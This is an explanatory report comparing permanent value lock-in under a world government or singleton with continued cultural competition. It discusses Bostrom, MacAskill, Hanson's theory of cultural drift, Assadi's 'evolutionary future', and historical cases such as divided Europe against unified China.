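# Value lock-in through a world government, compared with continued cultural competition

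## Locked-in values and continued competition: what is being compared

Value lock-in is a state in which a civilisation's governing values change little or not at all for a very long time. Much of the writing on the subject treats it as a danger, since cruel or mistaken values could last as easily as decent ones. But some writers on the long-term future argue that a world in a good state should keep its values from changing any further, and that this would require a single world authority. Others would rather let cultures go on competing, although many of them dislike the culture they expect to win.

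In a hypothetical world two or three centuries from now, wars have ceased, nobody goes hungry, and most people think their laws and morals are sound. They can set up a world government and instruct it to preserve their rights, their idea of a good life, and their limits on what a government or a parent may do. Or they can let cultures keep competing. Some peoples will then have more children than others, some will grow richer, and some will convert their neighbours. In a thousand years, the prevailing morality may be one they would have found repellent. It may also be better than theirs, and they have no sure way of knowing in advance.

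### The terms

A world government is a single authority that can make and enforce rules for all of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes proposals ranging from medieval schemes for one emperor above all lesser rulers to modern plans that keep existing states and build federal institutions over them.

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) proposed a wider term, "singleton", for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can put down any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. So would a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favoured one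 another and so disadvantaged anyone who stayed out. A government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would have rivals.

Definitions of value lock-in differ on how fixed values must be, and for how long. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines it strictly, as a state in which nobody can change the values any more. The philosopher William MacAskill, who gives the subject a chapter in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), uses a looser definition. According to *What is lock-in?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he means that one ideology or value system takes control of a region or the whole world and persists for an extremely long time. History already has examples of lock-in in this looser sense. *What is value lock-in?* gives the example of Confucianism, which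 became dominant in China after a short-lived dynasty collapsed and which later dynasties embraced until 1912.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper arguing that artificial general intelligence would make extreme stability technically feasible, gives a more exact definition in terms of probability. Global value lock-in happens at a given time if, before then, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside it. The state need not last forever; millions of years would be enough. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead speaks of key aspects of a civilisation's future that are almost impossible to change, which leaves unclear for whom change is almost impossible. The probabilistic definition also has a weakness, as the paper concedes. It does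 not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that rarely changes its mind because it has already thought so hard, but would still listen to a new argument. That difference will probably matter more than the number of years to anyone asking whether lock-in is preferable.

Cultural competition is the process in which societies with different norms grow or shrink, and conquer, copy or replace one another. It can work through contact alone. For example, Japan suppressed guns almost completely while it was quite isolated, then adopted them again after an American fleet appeared in 1853.

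Cultural selection is a change in which norms are common, caused by some norms helping their holders survive or spread. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, uses the rise of farming as its historical example. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered foragers when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, the foragers moved away, died out or took up farming. Yet early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than foragers. Farming was *adaptive* in the sense that it helped a culture persist and spread, which does not imply that it was good. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition produces and that almost no one would have chosen, though he adds that such a future could still be worth choosing.

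Norms can also change through cultural drift, in which the change gives nobody an advantage and nobody has thought it through. Formal dress and forms of address have faded in many countries over the last century, apparently without helping any society prosper and without any body deciding to drop them. The economist Robin Hanson reserves the term for more worrying changes, those that leave societies less able to sustain themselves.

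### What exactly gets fixed

People who argue about lock-in often have different things in mind. *AGI and Lock-in* gives four examples of what a very durable institution might preserve: reverence for a particular religion, obedience to whatever a particular group of humans would have wanted, a rule that civilisation makes its decisions democratically, and a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. These examples differ enormously in how much they leave for later people to decide.

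Reverence for one religion is a particular value, and the will of a founding group is indirectly one too. Fixing either would decide for every later generation what is worth wanting. Democratic decision-making is an institution through which people choose values. If an authority fixed only this, voters centuries later could still change their minds about animals, marriage, property or the worth of economic growth, though they could not abandon democracy. The weapons ban belongs to a minimal framework of rules that forbids a few acts and allows the rest. Bostrom imagines a singleton this minimal, which would enforce background conditions such as security so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it in daily life.

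The boundaries between these are not sharp. Most people who believe in basic human rights see them as part of the framework, while those who don't see them as somebody else's particular values. An electoral system also reflects a view about whose opinion counts. Still, the extremes are far apart, and an argument that works for one object of lock-in can fail for another. For example, a permanent ban on weapons that could end civilisation is much easier to defend than a permanent ruling on how families should live.

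*AGI and Lock-in* is most favourable to the middle object. It suggests that an institution might well be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. But building one might require some of the same procedures that could be used to fix specific values. MacAskill describes a closely related difficulty, the lock-in paradox, in which some institutions and ideas must stay fixed to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. His proposals include international norms against any one country becoming too populous, modelled on antitrust law. The paradox also applies to people who favour continued competition, because cultures can compete indefinitely only under a fixed framework of rules that prevents a victor from ending the contest.

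### One authority need not mean one morality

A world government can exist without fixing anyone's values. Bostrom makes this point about singletons in general. A singleton could contain a huge variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide what it should aim at. It might deliberately maintain different societies within itself to reduce the risk of going bad as a whole. The morality of such a world could change as much in two centuries as Europe's did between 1800 and 2000.

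Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up deliberately for a purpose from competition that arises from uncoordinated actions and serves no coherent purpose. Businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes can be examples of the first kind. Cultures might compete in much the same way under a world government, for example by trying to attract members, with conquest ruled out. This would preserve only some of what people value in cultural competition. A community that lost its members would lose peacefully, but the government would decide which ways of winning were fair.

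Values can also become locked in without any government to stop them changing. Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, complains that MacAskill conflates two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents deviation. In the other, decentralised competition in a stable environment continues until the fittest values have become the most common. According to Assadi, this second kind of stability could come about if technological progress eventually stalls, because no new inventions would then change which practices are advantageous, and one set of practices might dominate indefinitely. On a smaller scale, Confucianism outlived the governments that promoted it.

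This report compares a world government that uses its power to keep values fixed with a world of cultures that have no such authority over them. A third possibility is a world government that permits values to change. It is attractive because it might bring peace without fixing values, but critics doubt that it would keep permitting change.

### Where the question comes from

For most of its history, the debate over a world state was about war. Dante argued in the early fourteenth century for a universal monarch, partly because he thought two rulers of equal standing need a judge above them. Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) made the classic case for a sovereign within each state, saw much less need for one above all states, because states at war still protect the industry of their own subjects. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought a European federation was entirely rational but achievable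 only through a revolution that might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent over centuries.

Immanuel Kant's objection comes closest to the present question. He held that laws lose their force as a government's range grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" before collapsing into anarchy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he contrasts the peace of despotism, "on the graveyard of freedom", with a peace that rests on the balance of powers and their most vigorous competition. Pauline Kleingeld reads him as opposed only to a world state created by force. Fang (2024), in *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, replies that Kant thought most civil societies had begun in violence, so violent origins cannot be his whole complaint. On Fang's reading, the problem is that a world state has no rivals. A ruler who fears his neighbours needs wealth, which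 depends on commerce and therefore on some freedom at home. A ruler of the whole world has no neighbours to fear, and so lacks this reason to allow freedom. If Fang is right, Kant's objection applies even to a world republic that peoples had joined willingly.

Bostrom had used the word "singleton" in informal remarks published in 2002, and he set out the advantages and hazards of one in a short 2005 paper, which appeared in print in 2006. A singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonise space. It could also steer a population away from evolutionary paths that end badly, a danger he had discussed at length in a 2004 companion paper on the future of human evolution. This last advantage extended the case for a single authority beyond preventing war to include concerns about how unguided competition would change people. Bostrom thought life originating on Earth would more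 likely than not form a singleton eventually.

MacAskill's book put values at the centre, but he does not advocate lock-in. In a passage quoted at length in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, he writes that if lock-in is coming anyway, people should push for open-minded and morally exploratory values, and that removing the risk altogether would be better still. He wants humanity to go through a "long reflection", a period of safety for working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Hanson, who replied on the day the book was published, fears that any central power strong enough to arrange such a period, or to limit competition between nations, would itself be a likely cause of lock-in. He suspects that many people favour such powers because they believe they already know the best values and expect those values to lose. MacAskill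 thinks laissez-faire carries a similar risk, because the ideologies with the greatest military power would suppress the rest.

### What "worth preferring" can mean

One option can be *better in expectation* than another, meaning that the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, add up to a larger sum. It can also be *safer in the worst case*, meaning that its worst plausible outcome is less bad. These two criteria can favor different options. In an invented example, locking in values gives a 90% chance of a world worth 100 and a 10% chance of a permanent tyranny worth −200, while continued competition gives even chances of a world worth 80 and a world worth 20. Lock-in has the higher expected value, at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70, against 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 for competition. But competition is safer in the worst case, because its worst outcome is worth 20, compared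 with −200 for lock-in.

Bostrom fears that tail of bad outcomes because, under a single authority, "all the eggs are in one basket". When one state among many ruins itself, others may overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be otherwise. A bad singleton has no other states to do these things. But the invented figures make competition look better than it should, because they leave out the arms races that Bostrom also describes, some of which could end in extinction. Once extinction is included among the possible outcomes of competition, a cautious person no longer has an obvious choice.

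Calculating expected value also requires a standard for judging outcomes, and the parties may not share one. If the people of the good world judge the future by their own present values, a future that preserves those values will score well almost automatically. Someone who thinks those values may be mistaken in ways nobody has noticed will want a standard that allows for correction, and will get different expected values from the same probabilities.

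The remaining standard is *legitimacy*, which concerns who had a say in a decision and whether the people who must live with it could reasonably accept how it was made. Lock-in seems to do poorly by this standard because it binds generations who had no part in it, and it seems worse if the authority came to power by conquest. Locking in democratic institutions does better than locking in particular values, because later people keep some say. Competition also falls short. The foragers whom farmers drove off their land never agreed to agriculture, and by Assadi's definition an evolutionary future is one that almost nobody would have picked.

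Three questions remain. If values will otherwise drift or follow whatever competition rewards, is it better to lock in good values early, even though the authority that does so may fail? Would the locked-in values be the good ones people had in mind, or only those of whoever won the struggle to choose them? Can a person consistently want cultures to keep competing while disliking the culture likely to win?

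## How shared values drift when competition between cultures weakens

A society's values may change even if no one tries to change them. Robin Hanson thinks that competition between cultures used to eliminate norms that harmed the societies holding them. He thinks this competition has become too weak to do so over the last three centuries, so harmful norms can now survive and spread even as the world grows richer. He explains the theory at length in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, a blog interview with Ivan.

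Hanson starts from a view that few students of cultural evolution would dispute. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that humans adapted to so many habitats by learning from one another, not through individual cleverness alone. Hanson regards this learning as literal natural selection. Children get their genes from two parents, but people pick up habits from many others, including people their own age, so good habits can accumulate much faster than good genes.

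### Norms that nobody can change alone

A baker can try a new recipe tomorrow. If it sells, other bakers will copy it, and if it doesn't, little harm is done. But a baker cannot try a different law of inheritance, or a different view of who may marry whom, because these work only if the whole society shares them. Hanson's own example is organ donation, by which he must mean paid donation. Only Iran allows it, so the practice will spread only if Iran does conspicuously well and other countries follow.

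He compares such norms to the features that define a species. Animals can interbreed only if they share these features, so the features change when whole species thrive or die out and cannot improve through some members of a species doing better than others. Similarly, if a firm requires all its staff to document their work in a certain way, no employee can find out whether another way is better, but a rival firm can.

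Ivan objected that culture has no clean boundaries, since the finance departments of two companies may resemble each other more than they resemble the engineers at their own companies. Hanson agreed that the boundary depends on the behaviour. People can vary some habits within a family, others only within a firm, a city or a nation, and a few only if the whole world changes together. He worries about the habits that vary only at large scales, which include most law and morality.

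On this view, a society can be very inventive and still go badly wrong in its basic norms. A large, well-connected society will improve its software and car factories quickly, because millions of people can experiment separately and copy what works. It has far fewer chances to discover mistakes in its norms, such as those about how to raise children.

### The four parameters

Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for each way cultures can differ. Cultures flourish and split into daughter cultures within one region of this space, and shrink and die outside it. Natural selection can find better parts of the region, but it must first keep some cultures inside, which is hard because the region moves and cultures drift. Whether it succeeds depends on how many cultures there are, how much better they do inside the region than outside, and how fast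 the region and the cultures move.

Hanson estimates that around 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each a village and its surroundings with about a thousand people. Empires taxed and conscripted the peasants but mostly did not care how they lived. Nation-builders then turned these villages into a few hundred national cultures at most, often by force. In the late nineteenth century, the French state imposed a common language, common measures and a common market on its regions. Over the past century, national elites have merged into something close to a single culture. Hanson finds that ambitious young people from anywhere in the world try to convince him they would fit into any international organisation. He allows that someone might count ten cultures today instead of one, but ten is still a tiny fraction of the number in 1700.

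Selection among the peasant cultures was harsh because most of them lived close to starvation. A village that adopted a damaging marriage custom might not survive the next famine or war, and its neighbours would absorb whoever was left. Modern societies are rich, healthy and mostly at peace, so they can keep a damaging norm for generations. The main selective force left is the difference in birth rates, which works slowly. If a culture makes up a tenth of a population and grows one percentage point a year faster than the rest, it takes about 220 years to become half.

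Conditions now change much faster than that. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 1,000 years before 1700 and now doubles in less than 20. Over the 220 years in the example, the economy would double eleven times, and each time people would have to adjust to new kinds of work, cities, medicine and families.

People have also begun to change their cultures on purpose. Peasants generally tried to live as their parents had, and any change was too slow for them to notice. Hanson says that artists and intellectuals began to seek cultural change for its own sake in about 1900, and that youth movements followed once high schools and colleges had brought young people together. He says that in surveys he has run, the young won at least three-quarters of their conflicts with the old.

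In The Jim Rutt Show's podcast *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson defined drift as any change that comes neither from cultural selection nor from a programme that selection favoured long ago, such as an inherited tendency to behave differently in crowds or in times of plenty. Activism counts as drift under this definition, even though activists choose their causes deliberately, because they rarely ask whether a change will help their society to last. Their choices are therefore close to random with respect to survival.

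All these figures are Hanson's rough estimates, and his count of peasant cultures is less reliable than it looks. World population in 1700 was about 600 million, so there would have been hundreds of thousands of villages of a thousand people. But villages across much of Europe belonged to churches with firm rules about marriage, divorce and children. Hanson mentions Christianity as a possible exception, and it is a very large one for the family norms that worry him most. Variety has probably fallen a great deal since 1700, though from a lower starting point than the number of villages implies.

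### A small example

Suppose each culture has a 50% chance per century of losing an essential norm, and that cultures lose it independently. A world with only one culture then has a 50% chance of losing the norm within a century, while in a world with ten, the chance that all of them lose it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%.

Having many cultures protects a shared norm much less over a long period unless there is also selection between them. Suppose ten cultures each have a 50% chance of losing the norm in any century, and a culture that loses it never regains it. Each culture then has only a 0.1% chance of keeping the norm for ten centuries, and the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. If the cultures that still have the norm replace those that don't at the end of each century, so that every century begins with ten cultures that have it, the norm's chance of lasting ten centuries rises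 to about 99%.

The result also depends heavily on whether cultures lose the norm independently of one another. Suppose a worldwide fashion has a 20% chance each century of removing the norm from every culture at once. The chance of losing it everywhere is then at least 20% per century, however many cultures there are. Two hundred countries may therefore protect the norm little better than one would if their elites attend the same universities.

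### The evidence from habitats and industries

Nobody can rerun history with more cultures, so Hanson argues from biology and business. His post *To Innovate, Unify or Fragment?* reports that over the last half billion years evolution has been more innovative on land than in the sea, on coasts than far inland or in the open sea, and near rivers. Habitats there are fragmented and species have small populations. Simple theory predicts the opposite, since a larger population tries out more mutations. He concludes that competition between species must matter more than improvement within them. When Ivan asked how big the difference was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to check the papers.

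Fragmentation seems to produce more species. The number of species on an island typically rises with roughly the 0.3 power of its area, so an island a tenth the size has about half as many. Ten such islands with no species in common would hold about five times as many as a single island of the same total area. But the number of species does not measure how well adapted they are. When separate groups of animals have come into contact, those from the larger landmass have often prevailed, as many Old World species did in Australia and on remote islands. Hanson's fertile habitats are also changeable as well as fragmented, so it is hard to know which of these traits makes them fertile.

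The business evidence is also mixed. Hanson holds that fragmented industries innovate more than concentrated ones, and that industries improve mainly because good firms replace bad ones, not because firms get better. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found a similar pattern in American retailing in the 1990s, when nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from more productive new shops displacing less productive old ones. However, large national chains owned many of the new shops, and many of those that closed had been independent, so replacement worked very well there even as the industry became less fragmented.

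Hanson grants that larger cities, firms and economies innovate more per head. He can reconcile this with his theory, because better connections help people improve whatever they can vary alone, while testing what a whole society must share requires separate societies. Others put more weight on connection. Henrich (2009) proposes that cultural evolution has favoured institutions that connect people more widely, and that these increase both inventiveness and innovation. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* that diversity can help or hinder innovation, because people with different backgrounds have more ideas to combine but find it harder to understand one another. Neither view refutes Hanson, since his claim is about deep norms rather than inventions. But his best evidence on deep norms is that isolated empires have tended to rise and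 then fall, and plague, invasion or bad harvests could explain many of those falls just as well.

His observations about corporate culture seem more persuasive to me than the comparison between industries, at least as evidence that cultures are hard to control.

Firms are about the size of the groups in which humans evolved, and their managers can hire and fire people and profit enormously if they get the culture right. Yet firm cultures usually get worse with age. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson and his host roughly guessed that about two-thirds of attempts to turn a company round fail. Part of this decline may be an illusion. Companies that survive their first ten years are an unusually good or lucky sample, so we would expect them to become more ordinary afterwards even if nothing was damaging them.

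### Objections to the theory

Some critics say that the changes Hanson describes have a direction and so are not drift, a word that evolutionary biologists reserve for random movement. Hanson himself calls it a puzzle that about half a dozen cultural trends, including later parenthood and the expectation that parents give each child a great deal of attention, all lower fertility. He replies that selection may have been holding norms in place against a steady temptation, in which case they will move towards that temptation once selection weakens.

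This reply is reasonable, but it changes the theory. If wealth pushes every culture in the same direction, their failures are not independent, and extra cultures help only if some of them resist. Some of the change may also be sensible. For example, there is less reason to enforce chastity when couples have reliable contraception. Hanson's definition allows for useful responses to new conditions, but he has no good way to tell how much of modern cultural change consists of them.

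Societies can also abandon a bad norm because they see the damage it does, without anyone dying out. Hanson doubts that seeing the damage is enough. China's leaders know low fertility is a problem and have more power over their society than most governments, yet he sees them doing nothing on the scale a solution would need. But this is only one norm, and governments have not worried about it for long, so a few years of half-hearted policy are weak evidence of what people will do over two centuries.

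*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, raises a different difficulty: if a more fertile culture replaces a less fertile one, selection is working as it should, so for whom is this a problem? Hanson answered that it is a problem for people who value parts of the present culture that its successor would discard. So the alarm about drift comes from attachment to particular values, not from a neutral concern about whether cultural evolution is working well.

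### Fewer people, fewer ideas?

Hanson's forecast of decline also depends on the claim that innovation will dry up as population falls. In a simplified case, women in a society average 1.4 children each, while a stable population requires about 2.1. Each generation is then a third smaller than the last, and the population halves about every fifty years. If the number of new ideas each year is proportional to the population, all the society's future ideas add up to only about 72 years' worth at the present rate.

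In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after the interview, Hanson's interviewer quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution who are much less worried than Hanson. Boyd thinks modern science depends less on the number of people involved than villagers' informal tinkering did, because specialised institutions now organise it. He adds that extra people bring diminishing returns when complicated skills take longer to learn. He thinks ten billion people is plenty and would worry more about a population of 100,000. Richerson points out that formal education exposes each person to far more technical knowledge than they would otherwise encounter. Hanson replies that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics, and that the best models and data show innovation falling as population falls.

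Hanson's concern remains even if a larger population brings diminishing returns. If the flow of ideas varied with the square root of population, the total in the simplified case would double to about 144 years' worth but remain finite. Better institutions could keep the yearly flow steady despite the shrinking population if they doubled the number of ideas per person every fifty years, an improvement of about 1.4% a year. Nobody knows whether institutions can keep that up for centuries. Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, says his results only suggest a possibility and are not a forecast.

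AI might also do the work of the missing people. Hanson accepts that human-level AI, if cheap enough, would keep innovation going, but he doubts it will arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left. His interviewer finds this too pessimistic. Even if AI arrives in time, Hanson expects it to take its norms from human culture, and expects that those norms could drift as human norms do.

Hanson forecasts that world population will peak and fall, the economy and innovation will decline with it, and liberal norms will fade, because he thinks many countries adopted them only to keep up with successful liberal rivals. After some centuries, he expects the descendants of insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the Haredim to build a new civilisation. United Nations projections do show population peaking around 2080, but *Considerations on Cultural Drift* expresses little confidence in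 extending them for another century or two. Low-fertility societies can also last by recruiting. European cities survived for hundreds of years with more deaths than births because people kept arriving from the countryside. Hanson thinks such recruitment continues only while the larger culture remains big and attractive enough to draw people in. He may be right, but the four parameters can't be used to predict when that will end. One can accept that weak selection lets norms go wrong and still give the predicted collapse a fairly low probability.

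### A reason to stop change and a reason to restore variety

For someone who thinks the world's values are already good, drift is a reason to fix them soon. Waiting risks losing those values, and the changes it allows are no more likely to be improvements than mistakes. But fixing values affects only one of the four parameters, the speed at which cultures change by themselves. The environment would keep changing, and a world with one set of norms would have no others to select from. In the earlier example, an authority that cut the risk of losing the vital norm from 50% to 5% a century would have a 60% chance of preserving it for ten centuries, compared with 99% for ten independent cultures where the survivors replace those that fail. This comparison favours fixing a few broad principles rather than detailed ways of life, since people can adapt the details when conditions change.

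It also favours restoring variety, if anyone can find a tolerable way to do it. New communities would have to be insular enough to keep their children from leaving, and most people dislike such communities. Hanson has suggested letting profit-seeking firms run governments and even raise children, an idea he admits most people hate. In *The End Of Culture*, he dismisses as terrible or infeasible both returning to the harsh world of earlier centuries and dividing the world into insular units. Yet he writes that civilisations may go on falling and rising indefinitely unless people find a driver of adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

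Hanson now favours deliberate steering. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes*, he distinguishes between reversing particular trends, improving the parameters of cultural evolution, and giving the whole problem to a competent government. In his poll, 28%, 20% and 31% of respondents chose these options respectively, and the rest chose none. His own candidate for a competent government is futarchy, in which people vote on goals and betting markets decide which policies would meet them. He would give it a goal that people could treat as sacred and that a declining civilisation could not reach, such as having a million people live in space as soon as possible. *Nature, Culture, Or Law?* also lists a hard-to-remove autocrat who promises to fix the problem, though his tone suggests he would not believe the promise.

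This brings him close to the people he criticised in 2022 for wanting a central power to manage competition between nations. Several countries could try futarchy with different goals. But if one version succeeded and every country copied it, the world would again depend on a single set of choices about where culture should go.

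## What competition between cultures selects for

Hanson wants more selection between cultures because he fears what they will become without it. Whether more selection would be welcome depends on which cultures would win, and a culture may need only a small advantage to win.

### The selection rule

Let a culture's growth factor be the number of members it will have in the next generation for every member it has now. Births and deaths go into this number, and so do converts, deserters and conquered neighbours. The odds of one culture against another are the size of the first divided by the size of the second, and each generation multiplies these odds by the ratio of the growth factors:

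new odds = old odds × (growth factor of the first ÷ growth factor of the second)

Suppose a culture with 1% of the population has a growth factor 10% higher than everyone else's each generation. The ratio of its members to everyone else starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the culture reaches half the population when 1.1^n = 99, after about 48 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is 1,200 years. Few people would expect this, because after 24 generations the culture would still have only 9% of the population. Reaching half would take about 460 generations with a 1% advantage, and fewer than seven with a growth factor twice everyone else's.

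Only growth relative to other cultures counts, so a culture that grows by 30% a generation loses ground to one that grows by 43%, even if its members are thriving and more numerous than ever. This holds regardless of why one culture outgrows another. Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, gives the example of a people in Canada who used oracle bones to decide where to hunt caribou. On this account, the custom worked because it made the hunters' choices random, so the caribou could not learn which places to avoid, and it could last without anyone understanding this.

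The invented figure of 10% is not far from what anthropologists have found. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) collected records of local groups in New Guinea that had broken up or died out, mostly through war. Between about 2% and 31% of groups disappeared per generation, depending on the region. They estimated that at such rates, a custom that helped its group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to replace its rivals. Technology now changes far faster than that, and Assadi infers that a practice that helps a group at one level of technology no longer has time to spread everywhere before the next level arrives. If he is right, the last two centuries are poor evidence of what cultural competition does given more time.

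### What competition has rewarded

Farming spread because farmers came to outnumber foragers, although it left early farmers less healthy and may not have saved them work. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) compared the calories that foragers and hand-tool farmers got from an hour's labour, including storing and processing food, and found no sign that the first farmers got more.

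Most people alive today would still refuse to go back to hunting, if only because it could not feed them. But Assadi asks what people would have chosen beforehand. In the Hear This Idea interview, he says that whoever lives in the future will probably think their way of life reasonable. That seems right, so the winners' approval of the result is weak evidence that it is good.

War has rewarded the ability of strangers to cooperate in large numbers, which most people value. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (Turchin et al., 2013) simulated the spread of costly institutions that hold large societies together, on a map of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the model, societies with these institutions tended to conquer those without them, and fighting grew more intense as chariots and cavalry spread. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where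 and when large states actually arose, compared with 16% for a version without the spread of military technology. A simulation can fit for the wrong reasons, and horses also carried trade and messages. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that competition rewards only selfishness, since it also rewards cooperation within a society, often for use against outsiders.

Japan shows what happens when competition reaches a society that has managed to stay out of it. The country had largely given up guns but took them up again after 1853. As Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) point out in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, a samurai-dominated order had lasted for over 200 years, and Western customs and institutions that the elite had not wanted arrived along with the guns. The new government abolished the feudal domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and banned samurai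 from wearing swords in 1876. In 1877, its conscripts put down a samurai rebellion.

*The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (Howell, 2009) shows that peasants kept many guns to drive animals off their crops, so most retellings are too simple. Japan stopped competing to build better guns for war, and it could do so because no foreign power was threatening it.

### Divided Europe and unified China

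Competition may reward invention too. After the fall of Rome nobody united western Europe for long, while a single empire ruled China for most of the same period. In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that Europe's divisions protected people with new ideas, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. Hobbes, for example, wrote *Leviathan* in Paris during the English Civil War. Mokyr's argument also depends on contact between the divided countries. Scholars across Europe read one another's work and exchanged letters, so an idea that survived in Amsterdam could persuade people in Naples, which would not have happened if each country had been sealed off.

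The evidence is more direct for weapons. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Philip Hoffman uses old price records to show that European guns became steadily cheaper relative to other goods. He attributes this to a kind of tournament in which rulers of similar strength fought constantly, spent heavily, relied on gunpowder and copied whatever worked. China's emperors often had no rival of comparable size, and for a long time their most dangerous enemies were nomads, against whom early guns were little use.

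The case for division has weak points. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until late in the eighteenth century, and that England pulled ahead largely because it had coal in convenient places and access to land in the Americas. If so, several centuries of European rivalry had by then produced no great lead in living standards. In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li date the start of the gap earlier than Pomeranz does, but later than older European accounts did. India was also politically divided for much of its history without having an industrial revolution, so division cannot have been enough on its own.

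Comparing different periods of Chinese history avoids some of these difficulties. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), Tonio Andrade finds that Chinese armies innovated quickly when wars were frequent and fell behind Europe's mainly during a long peace that began in the mid-eighteenth century. This supports the link between rivalry and better weapons, but is much weaker evidence about science or industry.

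Division also had disadvantages. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) argues that China's central government taxed its people more lightly, so its population grew faster than Europe's in peacetime but suffered worse in occasional disasters. Europe was inventive, but it also fought the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a quarter of the people in the German lands. Rivalry between states also does not always last. China had competing states until one of them conquered the rest in 221 BC.

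### A future that nobody chooses

Assadi thinks competition could shape the long-term future as it shaped the spread of farming. He grants that it seems to constrain societies less today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive, and constitutions and religions can last for centuries without being the most advantageous ones available. But he doubts that people will always be this free to make uncompetitive choices. In the Hear This Idea interview, he reasons that because the laws of nature are fixed, there is probably a best way to do most tasks, so technological progress must slow as people approach it. If the population keeps growing after that, incomes will eventually fall towards subsistence, and people struggling to survive have little to spare for anything that does not help them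 compete.

The interviewer asked why people would keep multiplying until they were poor again. Assadi answered that software minds, if they ever exist, would be very easy to copy, and that groups with high birth rates might come to dominate, though he considers the point about birth rates unsettled. That point is the least secure step in his argument, because population is now expected to peak this century.

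He argues that an evolutionary future can be avoided only if at least one of three conditions holds. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but have bad long-run effects, though it would have to last. As Assadi points out, a government that ruled for a million years and then broke into rival states would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

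Strong coordination between independent powers could achieve the same result. His small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya, Turkey, which in the 1970s limited the number of licences and assigned each fisher a numbered spot by lot. The fishers moved one spot along every day, so everyone got a turn at the good places, and they policed the scheme themselves.

States find this harder, for reasons that Assadi takes mainly from the political scientist James Fearon. Rivals may have different information about who would win a war, and a state can lose a secret advantage by revealing it. Even if they agree on who would win, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose two countries both believe that the first has a 60% chance of winning, and the second offers it 60% of the disputed territory to avoid war. Once the first country has that territory, it is stronger, and nothing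 prevents it from asking for more. Large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks the agreement might help, but they require someone to hold the money.

The remaining condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a society ignore its competitors without being overrun. The inhabitants of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean effectively had this advantage until farmers had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may isolate groups of galaxies in the same way.

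If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who puts each factor at 70% must accept a probability of at least 34%, provided humanity survives. To bring the product below 1% with equal factors, each has to be under about 22%, so a person must be almost 80% confident of the opposite at every step. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, but he argues that only very confident beliefs about the future justify dismissing the possibility. The formula gives a minimum because satisfying a condition does not guarantee that humanity chooses its future. For example, a world government might still fail to choose the future if nobody in it understands the long-run effects of its decisions.

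He is also wary of his own conclusion. If competition overrides most human decisions, a decision to stop it may not accomplish much either. And promoting a world government increases the risk of worldwide tyranny.

### Could selection remove what people value?

Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways it could be nearly worthless, even with technology far beyond today's. Both begin with minds that run on computers, where copying and editing make selection very fast.

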